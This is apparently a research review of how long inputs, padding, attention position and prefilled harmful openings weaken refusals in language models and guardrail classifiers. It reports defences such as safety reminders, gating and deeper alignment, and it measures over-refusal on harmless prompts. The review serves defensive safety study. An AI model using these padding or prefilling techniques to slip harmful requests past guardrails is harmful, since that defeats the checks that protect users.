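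Chen and colleagues suggest that guardrails check for instructions at both ends of a user's message but mainly at the beginning of a reply. They did not test this, but it is plausible because a reply's opening often shows whether it is a refusal. The effect of position also varied by guardrail. At 8,000 to 16,000 words, the gap between the ends and the middle was 44 points for NemotronReasoning-4B, while PolyGuard-7B and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B performed well at every position. WildGuard-7B and ShieldGemma-9B caught almost nothing at any position.

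### Why the start and the end have more influence

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the advantage of early text to the causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones. Every later token can attend to the first token, so the first token influences the last one both directly and through all the tokens in between. Each extra layer adds more of these indirect routes. Wu, Wang and colleagues prove that in a model made only of attention layers with bounded weights, the first token's share of the total influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

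Real models don't behave this way, even very deep ones. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain why by including the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward from layer to layer. They describe one layer as a mixture:

$$R=(1-\lambda)I+\lambda A$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of attention weights, $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every token unchanged, and $\lambda$ is the weight on attention. Multiplying these mixtures across layers gives each input token's influence on the last position. The table shows this influence for a text of three tokens, where each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens.

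| Layers | Weight on attention, $\lambda$ | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 1 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 45% | 25% | 30% |

Attention alone moves influence to the first token, but the residual stream lets the last token keep much of its own content, so the middle token has the least influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ separately for each layer and compared the predictions with measured influence in 30 combinations of models and datasets. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the average mismatch was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory.

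That is good evidence about how position affects influence on average, but the theory does not account for the text's content. If a few attention heads give a request very high scores, it could still have a large effect from the middle of a document.

Many models also encode positions in a way that favours nearby text. The simplest method subtracts a fixed penalty $m$ from the attention score for every token of distance. A single layer then always favours the nearest tokens, but stacking layers restores some of the influence of earlier text. Wu, Wang and colleagues calculate that, with $t$ layers, influence peaks at a distance of about

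$$x^*=\frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

With 32 layers and a penalty of 0.1 per token, the peak would be about 300 tokens back. The peak moves closer with a stronger penalty and further back with more layers.

The U-shaped curve also depends on training data. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained tiny attention models to look up one of eight items in a sequence. The curve appeared when the answer was always in the first or last position in the training examples, but not when it was equally likely to be anywhere. Guardrails could have learned position biases from their training data in the same way, which would help explain why they differ so much.

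### How rotary position embedding works

In their dilution argument, Wu, Xiong and colleagues expect rotary position embedding (RoPE) to lower the attention score of an early safety instruction as the trace grows. They call the resulting loss of attention "a structural inevitability" in models that use RoPE. They derive this decay but don't measure it in trained attention heads.

RoPE is the usual way for open models to encode the order of tokens. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, describe the calculation, which has four steps:

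1. Split each query and each key into pairs of numbers, and treat each pair as an arrow on a flat surface.
2. Give each pair its own speed of rotation. In a head with $d$ numbers per query, pair $p$ turns by $g_p=\theta^{-2(p-1)/d}$ radians per token. The base $\theta$ was originally 10,000.
3. Turn every arrow by its speed multiplied by the token's position in the text.
4. Compare the rotated query and key as usual, by taking their dot product.

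Since the query and the key both turn, only the distance between them affects the result. The score at distance $r$ is

$$s(r)=\sum_{p=1}^{d/2}\|q_p\|\,\|k_p\|\cos(\varphi_p+r\,g_p)$$

where $\|q_p\|$ and $\|k_p\|$ are the lengths of the two arrows and $\varphi_p$ is the angle between them before rotation. The fastest pair completes a circle about every six tokens. With a base of 10,000, the slowest takes about 60,000 tokens.

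The argument for decay assumes that the query and key point the same way, so every $\varphi_p$ is zero. At distance zero, every cosine is 1. As the distance grows, the cosines of the fast pairs move out of phase and begin to cancel, and the total falls. Su and colleagues made this argument when they introduced RoPE, and papers such as *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) still describe decay as one of its properties.

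*CoPE* (2026) proves a more careful version. It compares a key that resembles the query with a random key, assuming that the entries of the vectors are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$. The average advantage of the similar key is

$$2\sigma^2\sum_{p}\cos(r\,g_p)$$

This sum goes up and down with distance but falls overall. A head that attends to keys similar to its query would therefore distinguish them less well from other keys when they are far away.

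### Whether trained heads meet the conditions for decay

Trained heads don't have to work by matching similar vectors. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any chosen distance, some key gets its highest attention at exactly that distance. This happens when the starting angles cancel the rotation. They also show that if queries and keys are random and independent, the average score is zero at every distance, so it doesn't decay.

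Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, measured queries and keys in Llama 3, Gemma and OLMo models. The queries and keys formed tight, separate groups that mostly pointed away from each other, so the typical attention score was negative. Matching queries and keys were roughly at right angles, so their scores were near zero, still well above the rest.

This is close to the opposite of the decay argument's starting point. If a score is negative, fading towards zero makes it larger. However, Wertheimer and colleagues also found that rotation made the average query and key point further apart as texts grew, up to the training length. Average scores therefore do seem to fall with length over that range, but they rose again beyond it.

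The decay argument also depends on the fast pairs contributing much of the score. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that the slow pairs had by far the largest values in most heads. The fast pairs mattered mainly in a few heads that attend to a fixed position, such as the previous token. Over a trace of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair turns by about 23 degrees with a base of 10,000, which lowers its contribution to the score by about 8% if the query and key are perfectly aligned before rotation. With Llama 3's base of 500,000, it turns by half a degree.

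The heads that retrieve information from far back in a text rely on slow pairs. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) hid a random passphrase in long passages from books and identified the heads that attended to it when the model answered. Zeroing 32 of the 128 numbers in these heads, chosen from the slowest pairs, cut recall from 100% to 18%, while zeroing 32 chosen at random left it at 98%. The effect was in the same direction in all five models Bayram altered this way.

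Bayram also counted such long-range heads in models with different bases. Llama 2, with a base of 10,000, had 42, and Llama 3.1, with a base of 500,000, had 47. The counts are close despite the fifty-fold difference in base, though the two models also differ in many other ways. The heads that matter for refusing a request may also differ from those that matter for finding a passphrase.

There is a mathematical problem as well. Wu, Xiong and colleagues say that the harmful text's term in the softmax vanishes as the score decays, but the softmax uses the exponential of the score. A score that fades to zero gives $e^0=1$, which is the same as for any other token with a score of zero. Rotation doesn't change the length of a vector, so the score can never fall below a fixed limit:

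$$e^{s(r)}\ge e^{-\|q\|\,\|k\|}>0$$

If a request's tokens start with attention scores 3 points above those of ordinary tokens and lose that whole advantage, each drops from about 20 times the attention of an ordinary token to the same amount. That would be a serious loss, but it can happen only once. Ordinary dilution continues as the trace adds more tokens, and it pushes the request's share of attention toward zero.

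Some evidence supports a strong preference for nearby text. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) reports that attention weights fall exponentially or faster with distance, except for the first few tokens. It uses this pattern to decide which parts of a text a model can drop from memory. The pattern may arise partly because nearby words are often the most relevant. It is also an average, so a few heads could still attend strongly to a distant request while most attend to the last sentence.

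Hadeliya and colleagues' agents also worked better with padding before the task than after it, which would fit an effect of distance. But if distance were the main reason reasoning models lose refusals, restating the request next to the answer should help more than the fixed safety reminder. Wu, Xiong and colleagues found that it helped less. A short summary of the request, combined with an instruction to check its safety, raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate by an average of 4.0 points over three disguises, compared with 6.8 for the reminder. For Qwen3-14B, the gains were 2.2 and 6.4 points.

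Rotary decay in some attention heads may contribute to lost refusals, but the decay isn't inevitable, and none of these measurements links it to refusal. The argument doesn't apply to the newest designs without a position encoding, such as Kimi K3.

### Attention sinks

Many heads attend to the first token whatever the text contains, and this token is called an attention sink. Xiao and colleagues coined the name in 2023 while trying to run models on endless text with limited memory. When the first few tokens dropped out of memory, the model's predictions became far worse. Keeping four of them fixed the problem, even though the first token is often only a marker for the start of the text.

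Softmax creates the need for a sink because it makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head can't lower them all at once, even when nothing in the text is useful. In a 15-billion-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues found that the first token received 46.7% of attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

The measurements by Wertheimer and colleagues show how a single token can attract so much attention. The first token's key is a very short vector, so its score is close to zero for every query. It therefore scores highest whenever all the other tokens have negative scores. Suppose the first token scores 0 and 1,000 other tokens score −8. The first token then gets 75% of the attention. If one more token matches the query and scores 3, that token gets 94%, and the first token drops to 5%.

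The sink's value vector usually carries little information, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Without the sink, the head would have to mix irrelevant text into every token. Some researchers think models also use the sink to store information for later layers.

The training task affects sinks too. Rizwan and colleagues trained models with about a million parameters to look up a value in a sequence. When the models also had to predict every other token, the first token received 31.6% of the attention. When they had to predict only the answer, it received 4.9%, and they were just as accurate. This makes sense if sinks come from the many positions where an attention head has to produce an output but has nothing useful to read.

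Developers can remove most of the sink by changing the architecture. Qiu and colleagues gave each attention head a gate that multiplies its output by a number computed from the current token. A gate near zero lets the head contribute almost nothing, wherever its attention goes. In their 15-billion-parameter model, this cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. A gate shared by all heads cut it only to 30.1%. Developers can also replace softmax with a function that can give every token a weight of zero.

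Gating also helped on long texts. After Qiu and colleagues extended the context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a benchmark for finding information in long inputs, while the model without gating scored 31.7. Kimi K3 has gates in the layers that attend to the whole context.

### Whether sinks explain lost refusals

The attention measurements by Chen and colleagues are evidence against the idea that sinks weaken refusal by drawing more attention away from the harmful text as the context grows. The attention that the harmful passage lost went to the padding, not to the first token or the guardrail's instructions. Repeating the passage didn't reduce the attention it received, so length alone didn't shift attention to the sink.

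These measurements are averages over all heads and layers, so a few important heads could behave differently. They also combine the first token with the rest of the fixed text. Still, the arithmetic suggests that padding should dilute the sink as well. In the example with scores of −8 and 0, the sink's share falls from 75% among 1,000 tokens to 23% among 10,000. Rizwan and colleagues saw a similar fall in their ordinary softmax model, from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768. But the first token's share grew from about 30 times an even share of attention to about 97 times.

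A sink could also cause problems by failing. Wertheimer and colleagues find that sinks stop working properly in texts longer than those used in training, because rotation spreads out the queries and keys until the two groups overlap. Some ordinary tokens then happen to score higher than the sink, so heads that should add nothing start to mix in irrelevant text.

Removing sinks may not make a model use its context more evenly. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that sink strength and position bias "moved independently" in their four designs, but the evidence is weak. Two of the designs never learned the lookup task, so their position results mean little. The difference between the other two was smaller than the variation between training runs of the same design, where the first token's share of attention ranged from 9% to 46%. The gates also stayed mostly open during the short training, so the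 experiment can't show what happens when gating works.

None of these sink studies measured refusal. Deleting the sink from a trained model wouldn't show whether sinks contribute to weaker refusals, because the model depends on the sink and would get worse at everything. A fairer test would compare models with and without gates, give them the same pretraining and safety training, and send both the same harmful requests at several lengths. If the gated model kept more of its refusals as length increased and did equally well on harmless tasks, sinks would probably be part of the cause.

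### Where to put a safety reminder

Developers can choose where to put a safety instruction, even if they can't control where a harmful request appears. *ReasoningGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) inserts a short reminder into the reasoning trace, prompting the model to check whether it should answer. The method finds the token within a window of at most 25 tokens that receives the most attention from the tokens after it, and inserts the reminder right after that token. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this token an attention sink, but it isn't the first-token sink that Xiao and colleagues described.

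This method was compared with two fixed positions in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. SorryBench, like AdvBench, contains harmful requests, and lower scores are better on both. XSTest checks for over-refusal, and higher scores are better. The first score in each pair appears to be for the trace and the second for the answer.

| Place of the reminder | AdvBench | SorryBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
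| Start of the trace | 0% / 4% | 4% / 24% | 0.37 / 0.56 |
| After the first sentence | 6% / 4% | 18% / 45% | 0.95 / 0.84 |
| Chosen from attention | 2% / 2% | 4% / 16% | 0.89 / 0.81 |

Placing a reminder at the start prevented most harmful results but made the model treat many harmless requests as dangerous. Placing it after the first sentence caused much less over-refusal but was far less effective on SorryBench. Choosing the position based on attention largely avoided both problems.

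All three positions are probably within a few dozen tokens of each other, so neither dilution nor rotary decay could produce such large differences. What the model has written before the reminder explains them better. Wang and colleagues found that the chosen token usually comes where the model has finished restating the request in its own words and is about to start working on an answer. Human annotators picked similar places.

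The comparison covers only one model. The complete method also samples ten continuations after the reminder and keeps the one that attends most to the reminder, so its success isn't due to placement alone.

Wu, Xiong and colleagues placed their reminder after the whole trace instead. Their results aren't comparable with those of Wang and colleagues because the models, requests and wording all differed. A late reminder is closer to the answer, but it can't remove harmful instructions that the model has already written in the trace.

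## Inputs and refusals longer than those seen in training

Apart from dilution and position effects, a model might refuse less reliably in long contexts because it learned to refuse in short ones. Refusal examples mostly have short inputs, so a long input is unfamiliar even if the model attends fully to the request. The examples also nearly always put the refusal at the start of the answer, so the model gets little practice at stopping after it has begun to answer. Of these two gaps, only the lack of long inputs could explain why padding a request weakens refusals, since a model can still refuse at the start of its answer after reading a long document.

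### How short the safety data are

The published recipes for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 used mainly short texts in preference training. The texts in public safety datasets are also short. Across the 17 benchmarks behind LongGuard, Chen and colleagues report average lengths of 8 to 182 words for prompts and 60 to 272 words for responses. Responses average 60 words in BeaverTails and 86 in SafeRLHF, both drawn from collections made for safety training. LongGuard's longest texts are about 120 times the highest of these averages. Commercial developers may have longer private examples.

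Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that training on short sequences could explain why their agents broke down far below their advertised context limits. They didn't test this explanation, and it wouldn't predict whether refusals would increase or decrease. With long padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused more and Grok 4 Fast refused less, and unfamiliar input could plausibly cause either change.

### What fails beyond the training length

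Length generalization means performing as well on sequences longer than any seen in training as on shorter ones. The relevant training length depends on the skill. A model may learn to read inputs of 32,000 tokens during pretraining but learn to refuse from examples a few hundred tokens long.

In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) studied a similar situation with harmless tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which can natively read 32,000 tokens, on inputs of at most 8,000 tokens and tested it on inputs of up to 128,000. One task, from the BABILong benchmark, requires combining three facts from a long text. The other, MRCR, requires finding the right earlier turn in a long conversation. The table gives scores out of 100. The length shown is the input length for BABILong and the upper end of a range of input lengths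 for MRCR.

| Task and training | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong, no fine-tuning | 21 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| BABILong, ordinary fine-tuning | 93 | 89 | 90 | 63 |
| BABILong, randomized positions | 94 | 93 | 90 | 84 |
| MRCR, no fine-tuning | 39 | 47 | 17 | 6 |
| MRCR, ordinary fine-tuning | 100 | 75 | 55 | 32 |
| MRCR, randomized positions | 96 | 80 | 73 | 69 |

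With ordinary fine-tuning, the BABILong skill carried over to inputs eight times longer than the training examples, but the MRCR skill dropped by 25 points at 32,000 tokens, which is within the model's native context window. A skill learned on short inputs can therefore weaken well before the model reaches its limit. How soon depends on the task and perhaps on the amount of training, since the model trained on 4,000 examples for BABILong and only 60 for MRCR.

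Longer conversations are also harder, so some of the decline on MRCR might have happened anyway, but the rows with randomized positions suggest that unfamiliar positions caused much of it. Under rotary position embedding with a base of 10,000, the slowest pair of numbers turns about 23 degrees over 4,096 tokens and about 188 degrees over 32,768. Most of those angles never occur when a model is trained only on the shorter texts.

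YaRN, a common method for extending the context, further slows the slowly rotating pairs so that their angles in a longer text stay within the range seen in training. It also adjusts how sharply attention concentrates. Mehta and colleagues combined YaRN with false positions during training. For a text of *L* tokens, they drew *L* different positions from a much larger range, sorted them, and assigned them to the tokens in order. This exposed the model to the large distances of a long text while keeping the training text short. They widened the range gradually, and the average MRCR score on longer inputs fell from 73 to 67 when they skipped this step.

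Randomizing positions lowered the model's score on MRCR inputs of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, from 97 with ordinary fine-tuning to 69. The larger Qwen3-14B showed no such drop.

Longer inputs can also lower accuracy when the model can still find everything it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into the facts and the question and put filler between them. With 30,000 tokens in total, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the facts and question word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

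Du and colleagues also hid the filler from attention, so the model could attend only to the facts and the question. The only difference from the short version was that these were further apart. Performance still dropped by a similar amount. Hidden tokens can't dilute attention, so this is good evidence that length can reduce performance in some other way.

Llama 3.1 can read 128,000 tokens, so its training had already covered the lengths in these tests. Its later training contained very few long examples, so it may have learned to solve such problems mainly in short inputs, but Du and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The tests covered mathematics, question answering and coding, but not refusal.

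Stronger models were less affected, except for Claude 3.5. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 1 point on multiple-choice questions and 7 on school mathematics, and Gemini gained 6 on the mathematics, but Claude 3.5 lost 68 of its 82 points on the multiple-choice questions. Claude's result may be unreliable, because the same table lists identical Claude scores for two unrelated tasks at every length, which looks like a copying error.

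### Why softmax attention flattens

In some tasks, the answer depends on only a few items, however long the input is. The maximum of a list depends on one item, while the average depends on all of them. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call the first kind of task sharp. Flagging a long text because of one harmful passage is also sharp in this sense.

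They prove that softmax attention can't stay sharp as inputs grow without limit. Suppose a head's scores for *n* tokens all lie between a minimum $m$ and a maximum $M$, and let $\delta=M-m$ be the spread. The weight on any token *k* is then

$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/\theta}\;\le\;\alpha_k\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/\theta}$$

where $\theta$ is the temperature, a number that divides the scores and equals 1 in ordinary softmax. The upper limit holds because the token's own term is at most $e^{M/\theta}$, while the sum of all *n* terms is at least $n\,e^{m/\theta}$. If the spread has a fixed limit, every weight must shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

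The rest of the proof shows that the spread has a fixed limit. A model's vocabulary is finite, so its starting vectors lie in a bounded region. Continuous layers keep them in a bounded region, and so does attention, because it only averages vectors. The queries and keys are therefore bounded at any length, and so are the scores. The result doesn't cover heads that attend only to nearby text, or replacements for softmax that can give a token zero weight.

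This theorem extends the dilution formula to its limit by proving that a token's score advantage can't keep growing forever. It doesn't establish how soon the flattening matters. On about 4,000 tokens of code, Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread of 5.7 in the heads of Gemma 2B, ranging from 2.3 to 14.8. At the average spread, a single token can receive at most 7% of the attention among 4,000 tokens and 0.2% among 128,000. At the widest spread, it can receive up to 95% among 128,000. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out some heads staying sharp at any length in current use.

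Training on short inputs does little to teach a model a wider spread of attention scores than those inputs require, so flattening becomes a problem when the model is given longer ones. Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. The task itself also gets harder as the set grows, because the runners-up are closer to the largest item.

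Their remedy, which they call "ad hoc", lowers the temperature when a head's attention is too spread out. It raised accuracy only to 57.7% with 1,024 items and 14.0% with 16,384, since sharper attention can't help much when the wrong item has the highest score. But the remedy worked better when they built it into Gemma 2B during fine-tuning, improving results on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks.

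### Scaling attention with length

Another remedy makes the attention scores grow with context length. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies them by $s\log n$, where $n$ is the context length and $s$ is a number that each head learns. A token then keeps most of the attention at any length if its score exceeds all the others by more than about $1/s$. Nakanishi chose the logarithm after training a small model to learn a separate multiplier for every context size up to 1,024 tokens and finding that the learned values followed a logarithmic curve.

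A model with 162 million parameters, trained with this change on sequences of 1,024 tokens, could find a planted number in texts about ten times as long. The same model with ordinary softmax failed beyond short lengths. However, Nakanishi had also raised the rotary base 50-fold in all the models without retraining them, which hurt the ordinary model even on short texts. Some of the advantage may come from better tolerance of the higher base. Replacing softmax after pretraining brought only part of the benefit.

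Scaling also helps in other small-scale experiments. *SWAN-GPT* (2025) applies logarithmic scaling to a model that has no position encoding in some layers and was trained on sequences of 1,000 tokens. With scaling, the model's score for finding planted information rose from 0.171 to 0.957 at 8,000 tokens and from 0.005 to 0.907 at 16,000. *Scale-invariant attention* (Anson, Wang and Aitchison, 2025) uses a different adjustment that depends on position, and it also improves prediction of long texts after training on short ones. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) finds that Nakanishi's method helps with almost every position encoding tested, and concludes that a good position encoding is necessary but not sufficient for long inputs.

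Theorists disagree about how fast the scores should grow with the number of tokens, *n*. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives growth proportional to $\log n$ in a simplified model. With less scaling, all the tokens' vectors collapse towards one direction, and with more, information stops passing between tokens. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) derives growth proportional to $n^{2/(d-1)}$, where *d* is the number of entries in a key. Between 1,000 and 128,000 tokens, $\log n$ grows by 70%, while $n^{2/(d-1)}$ grows by only 8% for keys with 128 entries.

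Hayase and Karakida (2026) offer a way to reconcile such rules in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, where they show that the right scale depends on how many tokens have scores close to the highest one. A harmful request surrounded by blank space would then need less sharpening than one surrounded by similar requests, and no single rule would suit every text.

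Developers already use scaling in larger models. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that combine scaling with YaRN and further training to extend the context from about 16,000 to 262,000 tokens. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) reports that Meta applies scaling when running Llama 4 Scout. These models show that scaling is practical at full size, but their developers changed several things at once, so we can't tell from them how much scaling contributes.

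Mehta and colleagues got less encouraging results. Applying YaRN only at inference, including its adjustment to attention, changed the average BABILong score on long inputs by about 1 point in two 7-billion-parameter models. Those models could barely do the task at any length, so YaRN had little skill to extend. But fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B with YaRN didn't help on average either. The model scored 81 on long BABILong inputs, compared with 84 when fine-tuned without YaRN. None of these studies measured whether scaling preserves refusals.

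### How much length alone costs a guardrail

LongGuard's repetition test gives a rough estimate of the effect of length without dilution. Average unsafe recall fell by about 18 points in that test, compared with about 51 points with padding.

The 18-point average probably hides large differences between guardrails. In the six that Chen and colleagues examined internally, repetition mostly kept the margin between the two verdicts steady or raised it, and they report no accompanying drop in recall. If those six lost nothing, the other nine must have lost about 30 points on average.

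Unparseable outputs, which count as wrong, may explain some of the loss. In these cases the guardrail gave no verdict, rather than judging a harmful text safe. With padding at the greatest length, unparseable outputs averaged about 6% across all 15 guardrails, and NemotronGuardV3-8B produced nearly as many as WildGuard-7B. If they were equally common with repetition, they could account for up to 6 of the 18 points.

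Exceeding the context window can't be WildGuard's main problem, because its recall with padding had already fallen from 86% to 14% at 4,096 words. That is far inside the stated 32,000-token limit of Mistral-7B-v0.3, the model WildGuard is built on. The limit may still account for some further decline on the longest texts, which contain about 43,000 tokens at roughly 1.3 tokens per English word.

The estimate could also be too low. If a text repeats a passage hundreds of times, a guardrail can miss most of the copies and still flag the text, but a real document may contain the passage only once.

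Hiding the padding raised the six guardrails' recall on long texts to 70%, compared with about 79% on 256-word texts. If the hidden padding still counted towards the passage's position, as in Du and colleagues' test, the gap of about 8 points would be a second estimate of how much length and position lower recall without dilution. The comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different sets of texts.

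Both estimates suggest that length alone reduces guardrails' recall, but less than dilution does. They don't show that short training examples cause this loss. None of these studies trained a model's refusals only on short inputs and then tested them on long ones while keeping attention to the request constant. The explanation is an inference from the shortness of the safety data and from harmless tasks that fail in a similar way.

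### Refusals that begin with the first token

The gap in where refusals begin has more direct evidence. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with the versions that had no safety training. They gave both versions 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written, and measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token *t* of the answer:

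$$D_t=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. The difference was large at the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the untrained model would.

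The opening words of a reply strongly affect the rest of it. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the version without safety training begin its replies with a short apology and refusal, its harmful compliance rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same change reduced the rate for Gemma without safety training from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe on ordinary tests by changing little more than the first few words of its replies.

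That protection fails if the answer starts differently. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never complied with harmful requests by default, but it complied 42% of the time when the researchers supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer. Further tokens had much less effect, raising the rate to 52% at 10 tokens, 56% at 20 and 57% at 40.

A short calculation shows why training can leave this weakness. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the product of two parts:

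$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\;P(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

If training pushes the probability of a harmful opening close to zero, the probability of a complete harmful answer is also close to zero, even if the model would always continue after such an opening. Usual training methods rarely teach the model to stop at that point. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, if 999 in 1,000 of the model's own answers open with a refusal, only one gives it a chance to learn what to do after a harmful opening.

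Limiting how much fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of a model's responses helps preserve its refusals. After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 88.9% of harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues strongly restricted changes to the first five tokens and only weakly restricted the rest, it complied with 4.6%. They also taught the model to refuse after its response had begun harmfully.

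These experiments used older models, but later work finds a similar pattern. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100 of the answer, suppression averaged 3.3 across three models with standard preference training and 9.0 with a version that trained in stages. Standard training therefore has some effect deeper in the answer, but much less than it could.

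A model that continues a harmful answer may still recognize it as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and reads the model's activations there. These separate harmful from harmless responses much more clearly than activations at the last word the model wrote, and the separation improves as the response gets longer. The model evidently retains information about the harm, but its activations at ordinary words in the middle of an answer don't show it clearly.

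Reasoning models begin their answers only after the trace, so if refusal depended simply on being among the first tokens the model writes, a trace of a few hundred tokens should already disrupt it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues found that refusal rates stayed level from 100 to 16,000 tokens of reasoning. The marker that closes the trace may work like the inserted tokens and give the model a new chance to refuse, but none of these experiments tested that.

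## Where in the reasoning trace refusal is lost

A reasoning model could lose its refusal as it begins the trace, while it writes the trace, or when it closes the trace and starts its answer. Researchers have found evidence for all three, sometimes in the same model. Where the loss occurs matters because the length of a trace can hardly explain a refusal that the model lost at the first token.

### The first token of the trace

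Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared DeepSeek's small reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with ordinary chat models from the same families. In the chat models, they identified the attention heads that contribute most to refusal and measured how removing those heads changed each layer's activations. This gave them a refusal direction $v_l$ for every layer. They defined the refusal signal at token *t* as the average over all $L$ layers of how far the activation points along that direction:

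$$S_t=\frac{h_{1,t}\cdot v_1+\dots+h_{L,t}\cdot v_L}{L}$$

While reading a harmful request, each reasoning model had a signal close to that of its chat counterpart. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's signal dropped while the chat model's stayed strong. The researchers call this drop onset refusal collapse. Over 100 harmful requests, the gap between the two signals widened at that token by 189% of the average signal size for the 8-billion-parameter model, 100% for the 14-billion and 20% for the 7-billion.

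However, the first token a chat model generates begins its answer, and a refusal often opens with an apology. In these reasoning models, the first token begins the trace, nearly always with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model goes on to refuse. Part of the drop may therefore occur only because the reasoning model isn't about to apologise yet. The 8-billion-parameter model's signal also fell at this point on harmless requests.

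Yang, Yu and colleagues then changed how the trace began. The table gives harmful compliance rates on StrongREJECT, in percent.

| Start of the trace | 7-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own words | 49.2 | 37.4 |
| One token, "Safety" | 20.1 | 4.5 |
| Four tokens about safety | 27.8 | 8.3 |
| Eight tokens about safety | 24.6 | 10.5 |
| Refusal direction added at the first token | 15.0 | 7.4 |

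Replacing "Okay" at the start of the trace with a single word had a large effect, and longer phrases did no better overall, so the opening clearly has a strong influence on the answer. That doesn't prove that the model normally loses its refusal there, since an early safety reminder could also restore a refusal that would otherwise fail later. All the phrases mentioned safety, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their meaning from the effect of removing "Okay".

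The eight-token phrase also raised over-refusal on XSTest, from 5.2% to 22.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 13.2% to 38.0% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

### Predicting the outcome before the trace

Whether a model refuses may be largely determined before it writes any reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on several thousand harmful and harmless prompts. They chose difficult prompt sets because the better models refused nearly everything on the easier ones. They used a vote among four guardrails to classify each final answer as a refusal or not, and tested whether a probe could predict the result from the activations at the first token of the trace.

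The probe scored a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliant answer 84% to 95% of the time (AUROC 0.84 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that saw only which word came first did little better than guessing, so the information was in the activations rather than the word itself. Within the prompt, the signal was weak until the last few tokens, where it rose sharply.

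These scores still leave room for the trace to matter. Suppose that a fraction $u$ of prompts could go either way when the trace begins, like a coin toss, and that the rest divide evenly between certain refusal and certain compliance. A perfect probe would then score

$$\text{AUROC}=1-\frac{u^2}{2}$$

With $u=0.4$, the AUROC is 0.92, although the model hasn't settled on an outcome for 40% of the prompts. Real probes also make mistakes on prompts where the outcome is settled, so the true unsettled share at that AUROC is probably smaller. But an AUROC above 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten outcomes are fixed.

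Ri and colleagues tested the trace more directly by writing eight traces for each prompt, cutting them at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length, and sampling eight answers from each shortened trace. If a share $q$ of the answers refuse, their measure of disagreement is

$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 after the first 20% of the trace and fell further as the traces grew. An average of 0.2 could mean that about 95% of the answers agree for every shortened trace, or that one shortened trace in five splits evenly and the rest are unanimous.

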